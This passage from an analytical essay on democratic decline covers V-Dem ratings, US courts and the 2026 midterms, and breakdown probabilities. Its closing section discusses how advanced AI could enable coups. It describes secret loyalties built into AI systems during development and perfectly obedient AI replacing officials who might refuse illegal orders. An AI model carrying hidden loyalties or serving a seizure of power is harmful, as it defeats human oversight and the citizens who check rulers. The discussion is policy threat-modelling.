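The country's own history is less reassuring. Lieberman and Mettler's *The Crisis of American Democracy in Historical Context* (2024) looks for four threats in earlier crises: polarization, conflict over who belongs in the political community, rising inequality and executive aggrandizement. Polarization alone nearly destroyed the republic in the 1790s, when the government made it a crime to criticize its policies. The first three threats were all present before the Civil War and again in the 1890s, when millions of African American men lost the vote, many of them for about 60 years. Lieberman and Mettler argue that all four are now present together for the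 first time.

Six periods are too few to show that four threats are worse than three. But the 1890s are evidence against the idea that the United States has been safely democratic for more than two centuries. National elections remained competitive and power changed hands in Washington, while millions of people, a large part of the South's population, were denied basic political rights, including the vote.

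### What the courts have stopped

Court rulings are some of the best evidence that the president still faces limits. Judges blocked the order on elections and the troop deployments. They also repeatedly found that Trump had appointed federal prosecutors unlawfully, which undermined the cases those prosecutors had brought against his opponents. Several universities won lawsuits over frozen research money.

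But Freedom House cites a July 2025 media investigation that found the administration had defied or otherwise resisted court oversight in more than a third of the cases it had lost. The Justice Department also sued all 15 federal judges in Maryland over a rule that paused deportations for 48 hours, but another federal judge dismissed the suit. When Trump and his allies called for a judge's impeachment, Chief Justice John Roberts issued a rare public rebuke.

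Even when the government obeys, a ruling may come too late. The Supreme Court often let the administration's policies take effect while lawsuits continued. In August 2025, Trump cancelled billions of dollars in foreign aid that Congress had approved, using a method that no president had tried in about 50 years. The Court let him go ahead without deciding whether the cancellation was legal. An agency that has lost its staff and money can't easily start again if it wins its case two years later.

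The Supreme Court ruled against Trump on tariffs in February 2026. He called the ruling "terrible", insulted the justices, and then imposed a new 10 percent global tariff under a different law. Nord and colleagues say he in effect circumvented the Court. A more charitable reading is that he accepted the decision and looked for another legal basis for the same policy, as earlier presidents have done after losing in court. Either way, he acted as though he could not simply ignore the ruling.

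Courts have therefore been better at stopping particular acts than at preventing lasting damage. Their ability to stop those acts still distinguishes the United States from regimes where the leader chooses the judges who hear such cases.

### The defence of presidential power

Some of Trump's defenders deny that he has weakened democracy at all. In April 2025 James Campbell, a retired political scientist from the University at Buffalo, told NPR that Trump was using legitimate presidential powers to deal with long-standing problems.

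The legal argument for much of what Trump has done is the unitary executive theory. Article II of the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to "a President", and defenders of the theory conclude that the president must be able to direct and dismiss everyone who exercises that power. They see an agency head whom the president can't fire as the real threat to democracy, because voters can't hold that official to account.

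Solicitor General D. John Sauer made this argument for the government before the Supreme Court in December 2025, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission. The Court ruled for the president in 2026, which makes it harder to treat every such dismissal as a breach of the rule of law. Someone who counts such a dismissal as evidence of authoritarianism has to argue that the law itself now gives presidents too much power.

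However, the theory offers little support for withholding money that Congress has approved. It concerns who controls the executive branch, and the Constitution gives the power to tax and spend to Congress.

A president can also use a legal power unfairly. Orbán had a legal basis for each of his main steps, and Levitsky and Way's account relies heavily on officials using lawful discretion, such as choosing whom to investigate. A president with full control of prosecutors could use that control to carry out the policies voters chose or to punish critics, and the unitary executive theory doesn't distinguish between the two.

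### Whether the experts are biased

Campbell also told NPR that most academics are on the left and that this explains much of their alarm about Trump. He is right that political scientists lean heavily left. In a 2018 study of leading liberal arts colleges, Mitchell Langbert found about eight registered Democrats for every registered Republican in the field. V-Dem keeps its experts' names secret, so outsiders can't check the politics of the people who score the United States, and its statistical model can't remove any bias that most of them share.

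The scores partly fit this suspicion. The LDI fell during Trump's first term and partly recovered under Biden. One would expect this pattern if the experts favour Democrats, but also if Trump really did weaken democratic institutions.

Other evidence makes it less likely that bias explains the whole decline. The political scientists whom Bright Line Watch surveys raised their average rating from 53 to 60 between April 2025 and July 2026, while Trump was still president. Freedom House lowered the American score under both parties, and in its latest report it also criticizes Joe Biden's pardons of family members and pressure from the left on academic freedom. Some signs of a weaker Congress don't depend on experts' opinions. The House held 362 votes in 2025, the fewest since 2001 except in the first year of the pandemic.

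Bias could still have made the fall look larger than it was. The best test would be to have a separate panel of conservative scholars answer V-Dem's questions for 2015 and 2025 and compare their scores for the two years. If they also recorded a large drop, political bias could not be the main explanation.

### The 2026 midterms

Before the midterms, Lee published predictions that could be tested against the results. She expected the president's party to lose seats as usual, gerrymandering to fail to protect the Republicans, and most losing candidates to accept defeat.

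There were good reasons to doubt her. At Trump's request, Republicans in Texas, Missouri and North Carolina had redrawn their congressional districts to gain about seven seats, and California's Democrats had responded with a map meant to gain five. In *Louisiana v. Callais* the Supreme Court then narrowed the Voting Rights Act, and several more states redrew their maps. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, had lost so many members that it couldn't carry out many of its duties.

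Przeworski (2026), whose research with Limongi is the basis for the claim that rich democracies don't fail, was worried too. He pointed to the Republican Party's much larger cash reserves, the investigation of ActBlue, and the Justice Department's claim to authority over state voter rolls. He thought disputes over the rolls could lead to a long legal mess after the vote.

According to Kenworthy (2026, *The 2026 US Midterms*), about 49 percent of eligible Americans voted on November 3. In an interview published six days later, Lee ranked the turnout as the second-highest for a midterm in more than a century (Sides and Lee 2026, *What the midterm showed about American democracy*). Democrats won both houses, with the largest lead in the popular vote since the 1970s. They took Senate seats in Kansas and South Carolina, where the party had largely stopped competing.

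The new maps did not prevent Republican losses, and some made them worse. A party with 54 percent of a state's voters can draw five districts so that it leads 54 to 46 in each. It wins all five in a normal year but loses all five if 5 percent of voters switch sides. North Carolina's Republicans had drawn a map to win 11 of 14 seats, but by Lee's count Democrats were on course to hold 10 of the 14. Lee also expected the number of Black members of Congress to hold steady despite the *Callais* ruling.

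A week before the vote, Trump promised to respect the results "if they're honest elections". On election night he said he was "absolutely willing" to accept them and blamed weak Republican candidates for the losses (PBS News, *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job,' blames Republican candidates*, 2026). By November 9 he was asking whether anyone believed the election had been honest and blaming voting machines, without giving evidence (Schneid, *Trump Casts Doubt on Midterm Election Results*, 2026).

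Lee had praised Trump's acceptance in the interview, which came out the day he reversed himself. But she had predicted that other Republicans would accept defeat whether or not he did, and at that point losing candidates were conceding. The chair of Mississippi's Republican Party, facing the likely loss of a Senate seat, said that nobody there was denying the election.

### What the Democrats' victory proves

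Lee concluded that her optimism had been too cautious. *The Midterm Election Strengthened Democracy and Showed the Limits of Subversion Tactics* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, finds that voters overcame attempts to subvert the election and improved the chances of a fair one in 2028. Kenworthy also called the result a victory for democracy, but not the end of the threats to it. Okafor, however, argues in *What the Midterms Taught Us About the State of America's Democracy* (2026) that American democracy is still "in the red".

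Oppositions sometimes win under competitive authoritarianism, so an opposition victory can't by itself refute Levitsky and Way. The opposition won in Zambia in 2021, Mauritius in 2024 and Hungary in 2026, and V-Dem had classed all three as electoral autocracies before those elections.

The result is still evidence that the United States is a democracy, because oppositions win less often when the government has tilted the competition. Suppose, for illustration, that an opposition facing an unpopular president wins this kind of election 95 percent of the time in a democracy and 50 percent of the time under competitive authoritarianism. Someone who thought there was a 40 percent chance that the country was competitive authoritarian should then lower that estimate to about 26 percent, which changes the picture somewhat but doesn't settle the argument.

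Trump's approval rating was below 40 percent, and Lee notes that Republicans lost about as many seats as the president's party did in past midterms under similarly unpopular presidents. If the government's pressure on donors, broadcasters and critics had given Republicans a large advantage, they should have done better. This is the best evidence so far against the claim that the abuses of 2025 made national elections unfair.

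It doesn't rule out a smaller advantage. Past midterms give only a rough prediction, and few presidents have been so unpopular. An advantage of two or three points could have gone unnoticed in a landslide and still decide a close presidential election. The presidency, the office whose powers have grown, was not at stake in 2026.

The next V-Dem scores, due in spring 2027, will include experts' first new assessment of American elections since 2024. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so the first scores covering divided government will come in spring 2028.

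## How long a classification stays reliable

V-Dem's current scores describe each country as it stood on December 31, 2025. People will rely on them until new ones appear in spring 2027, and some will rely on them for much longer. A country's classification may be wrong for 2025, or it may be right for 2025 and become outdated when the country changes. Better measurement reduces the first kind of error but not the second, which becomes more likely as the classification ages.

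### Whether the label is right today

V-Dem counts 87 democracies for 2025, with a range of 74 to 95. The true number would be at either end of the range only if V-Dem had mislabeled every doubtful country on one side of the line between democracy and autocracy, which is unlikely if its errors for different countries are independent.

The scores and margins that Nord and colleagues publish allow a rough estimate of each country's chance of being on the wrong side of the 0.5 cutoff for the EDI. Malaysia and Nigeria, at 0.50, each have close to an even chance. Kenya, at 0.56, has about a 1 in 6 chance of actually being below the cutoff. Adding up these chances for the 21 grey-zone countries gives about six wrong labels, three or four among the democracies and about three among the autocracies. Because these errors nearly cancel out, the total of 87 is more reliable than the individual labels.

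This reassurance does not hold if V-Dem's experts share a bias. By 2022, V-Dem's world average was 0.048 lower than the level predicted from countable facts. If every country's score is too low by that much, seven of the eight grey-zone autocracies should score above 0.5, and the number of democracies could be close to the top of its range.

The plus and minus signs help predict which labels will change. In the previous edition of the *Democracy Report*, V-Dem (2025) counted 88 democracies for 2024, with a range of 76 to 93, and put 17 countries in the grey zone between democracy and autocracy. Seven countries are classified differently in the 2026 edition. Guyana, Mauritius and Mongolia are now democracies, while Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Mexico and Zambia are now autocracies. All seven were among the 17 countries in the grey zone, and none were among the 162 outside it.

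A grey-zone label therefore had about a 4 in 10 chance of changing from one edition to the next. The perfect record of the other labels is weak evidence of reliability because it covers only one year. Even if each of the 76 clear democracies had a 1 percent chance of breaking down that year, the chance that none of them did would be almost even.

V-Dem rates the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada as electoral democracies with a plus sign, which means it is unsure whether they belong in the top category, liberal democracy. It puts the American EDI between 0.69 and 0.79, far above the cutoff for a democracy. The United Kingdom and Canada score 0.90 and 0.87 on the liberal component, above the 0.8 that a liberal democracy needs. Both must therefore have missed the top category on one of the separate questions about access to justice or predictable law enforcement.

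This can put a country in a lower category than one with a lower score. Canada's LDI is 0.74 and Italy's is 0.64, but Italy counts as a liberal democracy (with a minus sign) and Canada doesn't. Someone who needs a country with strong courts and a free press would do better to compare the scores than the categories.

Eight countries entered or left the top category between the two editions, and seven of them had a grey-zone sign beforehand. The exception was the United States, which V-Dem had listed as a liberal democracy with no such sign. The signs reflect uncertainty about a past year, so they can't be used to predict what a new government will do. Falls as fast as the American one are rare. V-Dem reports only 163 larger one-year drops in the EDI since 1789, or 0.64 percent of its yearly country scores.

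### How late a decline shows up

Ten countries appear on V-Dem's list of autocratizing countries for the first time in the 2026 report. Nord and colleagues give each one a start year, defined as the last year before the decline, ranging from 2012 for Croatia to 2023 for Kuwait and the United States. The median start year is 3.5 years before the 2025 data, so the median first recorded drop came 2.5 years before the data. The report came out in March 2026, which added to the delay for readers.

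The ERT rule lists a country only once its small drops have added up, so the delay in listing the ten declines does not mean that V-Dem overlooked large drops. A country that began to decline in 2024 or 2025 may not appear on the list until 2027 or 2028, so a country's absence from today's list is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

Past labels can also change. Each year V-Dem adds experts, corrects its data and recalculates every score back to 1789. New experts' ratings can change the model's estimates of how strict the older experts are, which can in turn change scores from years ago. For example, the 2025 edition classed Mexico as a democracy for 2024, with a minus sign, but the 2026 edition classes it as an autocracy from 2024 onward.

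Some of the seven changes between editions may therefore reflect revisions to the data rather than events in the countries. For the same reason, comparing a number in an old report with one in a new report is a mistake. The latest edition has consistent figures for all years.

Ratings of elections can be older still, because experts update them only in election years. If a country votes every five years, part of its score may describe an election held almost five years earlier.

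These delays matter most to people who can change course. Suppose a government shares sensitive technology with a democracy and can stop sharing it if democracy there ends. If the government takes two years to find out, it needs the classification to stay accurate for two years at a time. With a 2 percent yearly chance of breakdown, the risk over two years is about 4 percent. If the government can't take the technology back, it needs the classification to stay accurate for as long as the technology matters.

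### From a yearly risk to a thirty-year risk

If a democracy's hazard rate is h, its chance of surviving any one year is 1 − h. To last t years it must survive each of them in turn, so the yearly chances multiply:

chance of surviving t years = (1 − h)^t

chance of at least one breakdown = 1 − (1 − h)^t

| Yearly chance of breakdown | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 50 years | Years until the chance of a breakdown reaches 10% |
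|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.3% | 1% | 1.7% | 316 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 22% | 21 |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 64% | 5 |

One way to measure how long a classification stays reliable is to count the years until it has a 10 percent chance of being wrong. The last column gives this figure, which ranges from three centuries at the lowest risk to five years at the highest.

The three rates are illustrations, but each is close to a figure from research. Treisman put the American risk in 2016 below 1 in 3,000. On average, about 0.7 percent of the countries Freedom House rates Free have lost that rating each year, slightly more than the middle rate. V-Dem's data show 40 breakdowns between 2000 and 2018 among roughly 90 democracies at a time, or a little over 2 percent a year. Those democracies include many poor and young ones, so that rate would be far too high for Denmark.

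The formula assumes that the risk is the same every year. If it varies, the chance of survival is the product of each year's chance, (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) and so on, and a few dangerous years can add more risk than many safe ones. In the Good Authority article that gave the figure of 1 in 3,000, Treisman estimated that the American risk had been as high as almost 1 in 25 at times in the nineteenth century. It fell after the Civil War and rose slightly during the Great Depression. One year at 1 in 25 carries as much risk as about 120 years at 1 in 3,000. The thirty-year risk for a very safe democracy therefore depends mainly on whether it will go through a dangerous period, and the estimate for an ordinary year is little help in predicting that.

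### What the fall in liberal democracies measures

The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025, which is 16 years. The average yearly loss is:

1 − (31/45)^(1/16) = 0.023, or about 2.3 percent

Countries that leave the top category usually remain democracies. The United States, for example, left it for 2025 and is still a democracy by V-Dem's measure. The yearly rate of leaving is therefore not the yearly chance that a liberal democracy fails, and it doesn't imply that about half of them will be gone in 30 years.

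The number of countries in the top category also doesn't show how often countries leave it, because new arrivals offset some of the departures. Jamaica, South Africa and the United States were in the category in the 2025 edition but not in the 2026 one, while Austria, Cyprus, Lithuania, South Korea, and Trinidad and Tobago joined it. The total rose from 29 to 31, even though about a tenth of the original group had left.

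Over 16 years, the number of countries that leave the group can be much larger than the net loss. For example, if one country had joined each year, 30 would have had to leave for the total to fall by 14. The exit rate would then be about 5 percent a year, twice the rate of net loss. However, the total peaked in 2009, and measuring from a peak makes the decline look faster than it would from most other years.

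A better method is to measure the share of existing democracies that fail each year. Treisman did this for several measures of democracy, with data up to about 2020, and found that recent failure rates were not historically unusual. The possible exception was the rate at which countries stopped being liberal democracies on V-Dem's measure. This fits the other evidence, in which declines in democratic quality stand out more than breakdowns.

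### Countries that leave and come back

The survival formula stops at the first breakdown, but many democracies recover. A simple way to include recovery is to let a country move between two states, democracy and autocracy. Suppose that a democracy has a 2 percent chance of breaking down each year, and that a country that has lost its democracy has a 5 percent chance of regaining it. These rates are illustrations. If p is the chance that the country is a democracy this year, the chance for next year is:

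next year's chance = p × 0.98 + (1 − p) × 0.05

The first term covers democracies that survive and the second covers autocracies that recover. A country that starts as a democracy has a 98 percent chance of being one after a year and a 96.1 percent chance after two. Repeating the step gives a general formula:

chance of being a democracy in year t = 5/7 + 2/7 × 0.93^t

The chance that the country is a democracy in year 30 is 75 percent. The chance that it remains one for the whole 30 years is only 55 percent, the same as in the simpler model. The 20-point difference is the chance that it stops being a democracy at some point but is one again in year 30.

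The 55 percent figure applies when a single authoritarian government could do permanent harm. For example, if a country were permanently given control of a powerful AI system, an autocrat could use it to crush the opposition, and a return to democracy ten years later would not undo the harm. The 75 percent figure applies when only the final date matters, as with a fund that will pass to the country's government in 30 years. For residents and others who benefit from democracy year by year, the share of years spent as a democracy matters more. In this example that share averages 83 percent, so the country spends an average of about five of the 30 years as an autocracy.

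The formula also shows how quickly a country's current classification becomes less useful for predicting its future one. In 2035, this country would be 48 percentage points more likely to be a democracy than an otherwise identical one that had just lost its democracy in 2025. By 2055, the gap would be only 11 points, so knowing which of the two was a democracy in 2025 would help little in guessing which will be one then. The comparison doesn't apply to long-standing autocracies such as China, where a 5 percent yearly chance of becoming a democracy would be hard to justify.

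Real recoveries don't happen at a constant rate. A 5 percent yearly chance means an average wait of 20 years, but most recorded recoveries began within about five years of the start of the decline, so the example overstates how long countries stay autocratic. However, it also gives a restored democracy the same 2 percent risk as before, even though recent recoveries have often been fragile.

### Doubt about the yearly risk itself

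The hardest number to know is the yearly risk. Someone may find Treisman's estimate convincing and still worry that it leaves out something important, such as what the current leaders intend to do. Suppose that person is 90 percent confident that the risk is 1 in 3,000 a year and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is really 2 percent. The chance of a breakdown within 30 years is then:

0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 45% = 5.4%

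That is more than five times the risk under the optimistic estimate the person favours. More than four-fifths of it comes from the estimate the person thinks is probably wrong. Making the optimistic estimate ten times lower, at 1 in 30,000, would reduce the total only to 4.6 percent. The probability that the country isn't safe therefore matters more than whether the risk in a safe country is 1 in 3,000 or 1 in 30,000.

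The result depends heavily on the probability given to the higher risk, which no dataset provides. Raising that probability from 1 percent to 50 percent raises the thirty-year chance from 1.4 percent to 23 percent. Ten percent seems a modest allowance for the limits of Treisman's model, given how few rich, old democracies have seriously declined.

Averaging the two yearly risks before applying the survival formula gives 6.7 percent. This is too high because the average stays fixed, while each year the country survives makes the lower risk slightly more likely to be the true one. After ten years without a breakdown, the probability of the higher risk should fall only from 10 percent to about 8 percent, because even a democracy with a 2 percent yearly risk would usually last that long.

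### When many countries fail together

People often rely on a group of democracies, such as an alliance, rather than on one country. The risk to the group depends on whether breakdowns happen independently or in waves. If 20 democracies each have a 14 percent chance of breaking down within 30 years, and the breakdowns are independent, about three will probably break down, and there is only a 0.4 percent chance that eight or more will.

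Now suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance of a worldwide wave during those 30 years. Each country has a 44 percent chance of breaking down if there is a wave and a 4 percent chance if there isn't. Each country's overall risk is still 14 percent, but the chance that eight or more break down rises to about 18 percent, and the chance that none do rises from 5 percent to 33 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that a group can be much less secure than its members' separate risks suggest.

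Democratic declines have come in both gradual and sudden waves. In V-Dem's data, the largest one-year drop in any country's LDI was 0.49, in the Netherlands in 1940. Germany invaded the Netherlands and several other democracies that year, and nothing about Dutch courts or voters would have predicted the drop. Influences less violent than invasion can also spread across borders. In some of Treisman's results, democracies with more democratic neighbours were less likely to fail, which implies that one country's breakdown raises the risk for those nearby.

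Waves also make the historical record less informative than its size suggests. Twenty democracies observed for 30 years provide 600 country-years, but if they all lived through the same calm period, those data provide little evidence of how they would do in a bad one. Using only the decades since 1945 leaves out the worst period for rich democracies, but including the 1930s and 1940s gives weight to conditions that may never return. There have been only about three worldwide reversals since 1900, too few to establish how often to expect one.

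### How well forecasts have done

Forecasts for a single low-risk country are almost impossible to check. V-Dem and Freedom House both still classed the United States as a democracy at the end of 2025, nine years after the year covered by Treisman's 1 in 3,000 estimate. The chance of remaining a democracy for nine years is 99.7 percent at that annual risk and 83 percent at an annual risk of 2 percent, so the outcome barely favours the lower estimate.

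Treisman's estimate, which used Polity's data, implies about a 1 in 750 chance of an American democratic breakdown within four years, but Polity recorded one in 2020. Treisman argues that Polity broke its own rules, and other raters' scores support that view. Whether a forecast failed can therefore depend on a disputed label. Someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that the higher risk estimate was right should have raised it to about 87 percent if they accepted Polity's label, but had no reason to change it if they rejected the label.

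Forecasts for many countries at once are easier to check. Treisman used data up to 1999 to predict how many democracies would fail by 2018. The predicted totals were close to the actual numbers on three measures, but only half the actual number on V-Dem's. This test was easier than a real forecast because the events had already happened, so a researcher knows which explanations have worked.

V-Dem's Watchlist comes closer to a real forecast. It names countries that have moved at least 0.075 of the 0.1 needed to count as autocratizing or democratizing. Nord and colleagues mention seven countries that were on last year's list as possible autocratizers. Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia and Togo now count as autocratizing, and Cyprus, Namibia and Russia are still on the Watchlist. That is a good result, but countries on the list need only a small further change to qualify, and the success rate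 would be lower if last year's list also included countries that have since recovered.

The declines that the Watchlist missed matter more. Of the ten new autocratizers, Croatia and Italy were at least halfway to the threshold last year, but Nord and colleagues report no such warning for Cambodia, Kuwait, the United Kingdom or the United States. Kuwait and the United States had two of the steepest recent declines. The method extrapolates from a decline that has already begun, so it works for slow erosion but fails when a ruler acts suddenly. This year's Watchlist includes five democracies: Bulgaria, Cyprus, Namibia, Portugal and Vanuatu.

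Predictions based on judgment have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. Jean-François Revel was gloomy about democracy in the early 1980s, just before it spread across Latin America and Eastern Europe. Treisman points out that most commentators in the mid-1990s were celebrating democracy's triumph, although by some measures it was no more widespread then than in 2020. More recently, the political scientists in Bright Line Watch's surveys have tended to overestimate the chance of bad events.

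In their commentary on the *Democracy Report*, four of V-Dem's principal investigators decline to make forecasts, saying that their data cover only the past and that people often read too much into current trends.

To build a proper record, someone would have to publish a yearly chance of breakdown for every democracy, name the measure that decides the outcome, and compare the forecasts with what happened. At an average annual risk of 2 percent, today's 87 democracies would produce about 17 breakdowns in a decade, enough to show whether the average was roughly right. Testing the forecasts for rich, established democracies would take much longer. If 30 of them each had an annual risk of 0.5 percent, there would be a 22 percent chance of no breakdowns in ten years, so a decade without breakdowns could not rule out a risk 15 times Treisman's estimate.

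## Whether advanced AI changes the odds

The historical rates of democratic breakdown come from a time when leaders needed many people to carry out their orders. Advanced AI could do some of that work, which would make the old rates a poor guide. The rates also matter to an argument made by some people in the AI industry, that democracies should lead in AI because they would handle it more safely than autocracies.

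### The argument that democracies should lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from 2024. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) could be as decisive as the technology that let an American-led coalition defeat Iraq in a 100-hour ground war in 1991. He thought a dictator with that lead could dominate other countries and stay in power permanently, so the United States and its allies had to develop superintelligence first.

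In another essay in the series, *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028, and that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. He trusted the government more than private companies because its courts, laws and norms had lasted for hundreds of years. One norm he mentioned is that generals refuse illegal orders. He thought the government would be needed "regardless of the Administration", so his argument depends on these checks holding under any president.

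The two essays are hard to reconcile. Aschenbrenner warns in the first that a robotic army, programmed to obey perfectly, would free a dictator from the risk of a coup. With the same army, an American president could have illegal orders carried out even if generals refused. He also suggests safeguards, such as Senate confirmation for the project's key officials and a coalition of allies that could check one another.

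Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, assumes less about the government. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* was mostly about AI's benefits, but Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* notes that he also imagined AI securing the long-term dominance of Western democracies. Amodei called this strategy an "entente". In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls it fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests.

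Amodei has since put more weight on the danger from democracies themselves. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second among the actors he worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party. He still wants to arm them with AI, "carefully and within limits", but says that some safeguards against governments turning it on their own people are already eroding in some democracies. He considers using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate.

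That June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Members would have to adopt safeguards against AI-powered repression. He has also called for slower AI development, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

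A coalition could exclude a small member that stopped being a democracy, but it would have much more trouble excluding the United States, whose companies design the most capable chips. Amodei's plan therefore still depends heavily on the United States remaining a democracy, though he doesn't take that for granted.

The argument requires only that democracies be safer than the alternative, even if they might not last. China is already an autocracy, so a democracy with a 14 percent chance of breaking down within 30 years could still be the better choice. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also asks why the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. If the United States lost control of such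 an AI, having a stable democracy would not protect it.

### Why leaders have needed other people

When South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, the troops he sent to parliament did not drag out the lawmakers who were about to vote it down, but machines that obeyed every order might have done so.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups*, a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. They think AI that outperforms top human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking could be used to stage a coup, even in an established democracy. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt one.

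They give three reasons why such AI would make coups easier. Leaders could use AI systems loyal only to them in place of people who might refuse an order. Someone could build a secret loyalty into a system during its development, and a government or army that later used it might not notice. Finally, a few people could have sole access to the most powerful AI and use it to plan a takeover more skillfully than anyone else could.

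If AI can replace some of the groups a leader needs for an illegal takeover, fewer groups can stop it by refusing to cooperate. Suppose a takeover needs five groups, such as the army, the police and election officials, and each has an even chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the takeover succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). If AI can do the work of three of them, the chance of success rises to 25 percent (0.5^2). These numbers are only illustrative, because real groups watch one another before choosing a side.

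When democracies fall now, it is usually to elected leaders rather than coups, and AI's effect on these cases is less clear. AI can't replace the voters who gave Orbán the majority he needed to rewrite Hungary's constitution. But in an interview with Wiblin (2025), Davidson described elected leaders using AI to dismantle checks and balances as one of three routes to a seizure of power, along with a military coup and a private group building its own AI-controlled forces.

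AI could make it easier for elected leaders to put pressure on critics. Officials can investigate or audit only as many people as their staff can handle, which limits the reprisals that Levitsky and Way describe. Amodei, for example, thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Sorting through the recordings used to be impractical, but AI could transcribe them all and identify disloyal citizens.

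AI might also weaken the protection that wealth gives democracies. 80,000 Hours, which published the Davidson interview, argues that industrial economies helped democracy because countries needed educated and empowered citizens to stay competitive, and that AI could reverse this. Oil states, the usual exception to the rule that rich democracies survive, may show what would happen, because their governments can collect a large income without relying on most citizens' work. If AI did most of the work in a rich democracy, and a few companies or the state controlled the AI, that country might come to resemble an oil state more than the rich democracies in Treisman's data.

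### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence so far that AI helps governments control their citizens comes from a narrower technology, facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition companies, including 28,023 by police and other security agencies.

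Security agencies bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (a district below the level of a province) rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations. Local officials might have bought the technology anyway because they expected trouble, so Beraja and colleagues also looked only at unrest that weather helped explain. This gave larger estimates of 0.35 to 0.38. But that method involves a random step, and the median over 100 repetitions was 0.24, so the true effect is probably closer to 0.2 than to 0.35.

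The researchers tested whether the technology worked by comparing unrest across prefectures during weather that usually leads to it. The same weather produced less unrest where security agencies had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, which suggests that police use reduced the unrest, rather than some general feature of places that buy AI.

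The study also supports the idea that AI replaces people. A year after buying the technology, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs instead of patrol duties. Policing is still far from fully automated, but this shows a government needing fewer people on the street to keep control.

The companies benefited too. Two years after its first contract from a place with recent unrest, a typical firm had released about 49 percent more software than it otherwise would have, including products for ordinary businesses. Such contracts also tripled a firm's likelihood of starting to export. This is a reason to doubt that autocracies will fall behind because repression stifles innovation, at least in technologies that are useful for repression.

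Beraja and colleagues caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI, and later events support them. In November 2022, protests against Covid restrictions spread to many Chinese cities despite surveillance cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Because the study covers a country that was already an autocracy, it is evidence that AI can make an autocracy harder to remove, but it doesn't show that AI makes democracies more likely to break down.

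### What could keep the risk down

Laws could limit what governments do with AI. In the June essay, Amodei proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, including by the police. He would also bar government agencies from buying the personal data that companies collect and analyzing it in bulk. Courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, would have some control over autonomous weapons used abroad, and judges or a legal review panel might have an off switch.

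Who holds the switch would matter a great deal. The president can now fire the heads of independent agencies, so a panel inside the executive branch might not stay independent for long, and a court would be safer. Amodei also suggests that developers train the systems to refuse unlawful orders. That would help against a coup but much less against executive aggrandizement, since an AI system that followed the law would have carried out each of Orbán's main steps.

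AI could also strengthen the institutions that oversee the government. *Liberty by Design*, a book on AI and government, argues that laws alone will not control an executive branch that has superintelligence, and that legislatures and courts should use AI to expand their own oversight while people stay in charge. A congressional committee could then check every contract an agency signs instead of a small sample. But this would help only if legislators want to oversee the executive, and a majority from the president's own party may not.

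Wide access to AI could help the government's targets. Amodei wants anyone facing legal or regulatory action to have AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. Fighting an unjustified case would then cost less, which would make such cases a weaker form of reprisal. Cheaper legal advice would be less helpful to a university whose research money the government had already frozen.

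Davidson and colleagues recommend giving several groups access to the most advanced systems, checking the systems for secret loyalties, and having governments buy critical AI from more than one supplier. These measures conflict with the secrecy that Aschenbrenner thinks is needed to stop China from stealing the technology. He wants the core researchers in a secure facility under constant monitoring, and he opposes releasing the best models openly. These restrictions might protect a democracy's lead over its rivals, but they would leave fewer people able to notice or resist a takeover from within.

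The failure of an earlier prediction about the internet is another reason for caution. In 2000 President Bill Clinton compared China's attempts to control the internet to nailing jello to the wall, and many people shared his expectation that it would undermine dictatorships. China's government learned to censor it instead. Predictions that AI will entrench autocrats could similarly be wrong if citizens, courts and companies adapt. The comparison is imperfect because the internet changed how people communicate and organize, while AI might replace soldiers and officials.

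### Two years or thirty

How long a country's classification needs to stay reliable depends on when powerful AI arrives. Amodei uses the term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. In June 2026 he wrote that it would likely arrive if AI kept improving at its established rate for another year or two. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028. But Amodei has also said that powerful AI could be considerably further off, and some researchers still expect to wait a decade or more.

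If advanced AI arrives in 2028, Donald Trump will be president, since his term runs until January 2029. If it arrives in 2030, the winner of the 2028 election will be president, and the experts in Bright Line Watch's survey expect American democracy to fare very differently depending on who wins. On these timelines, the important questions are who holds office and whether they obey the courts. Yearly ratings may come too late to help, since V-Dem often lists a decline only years after it begins.

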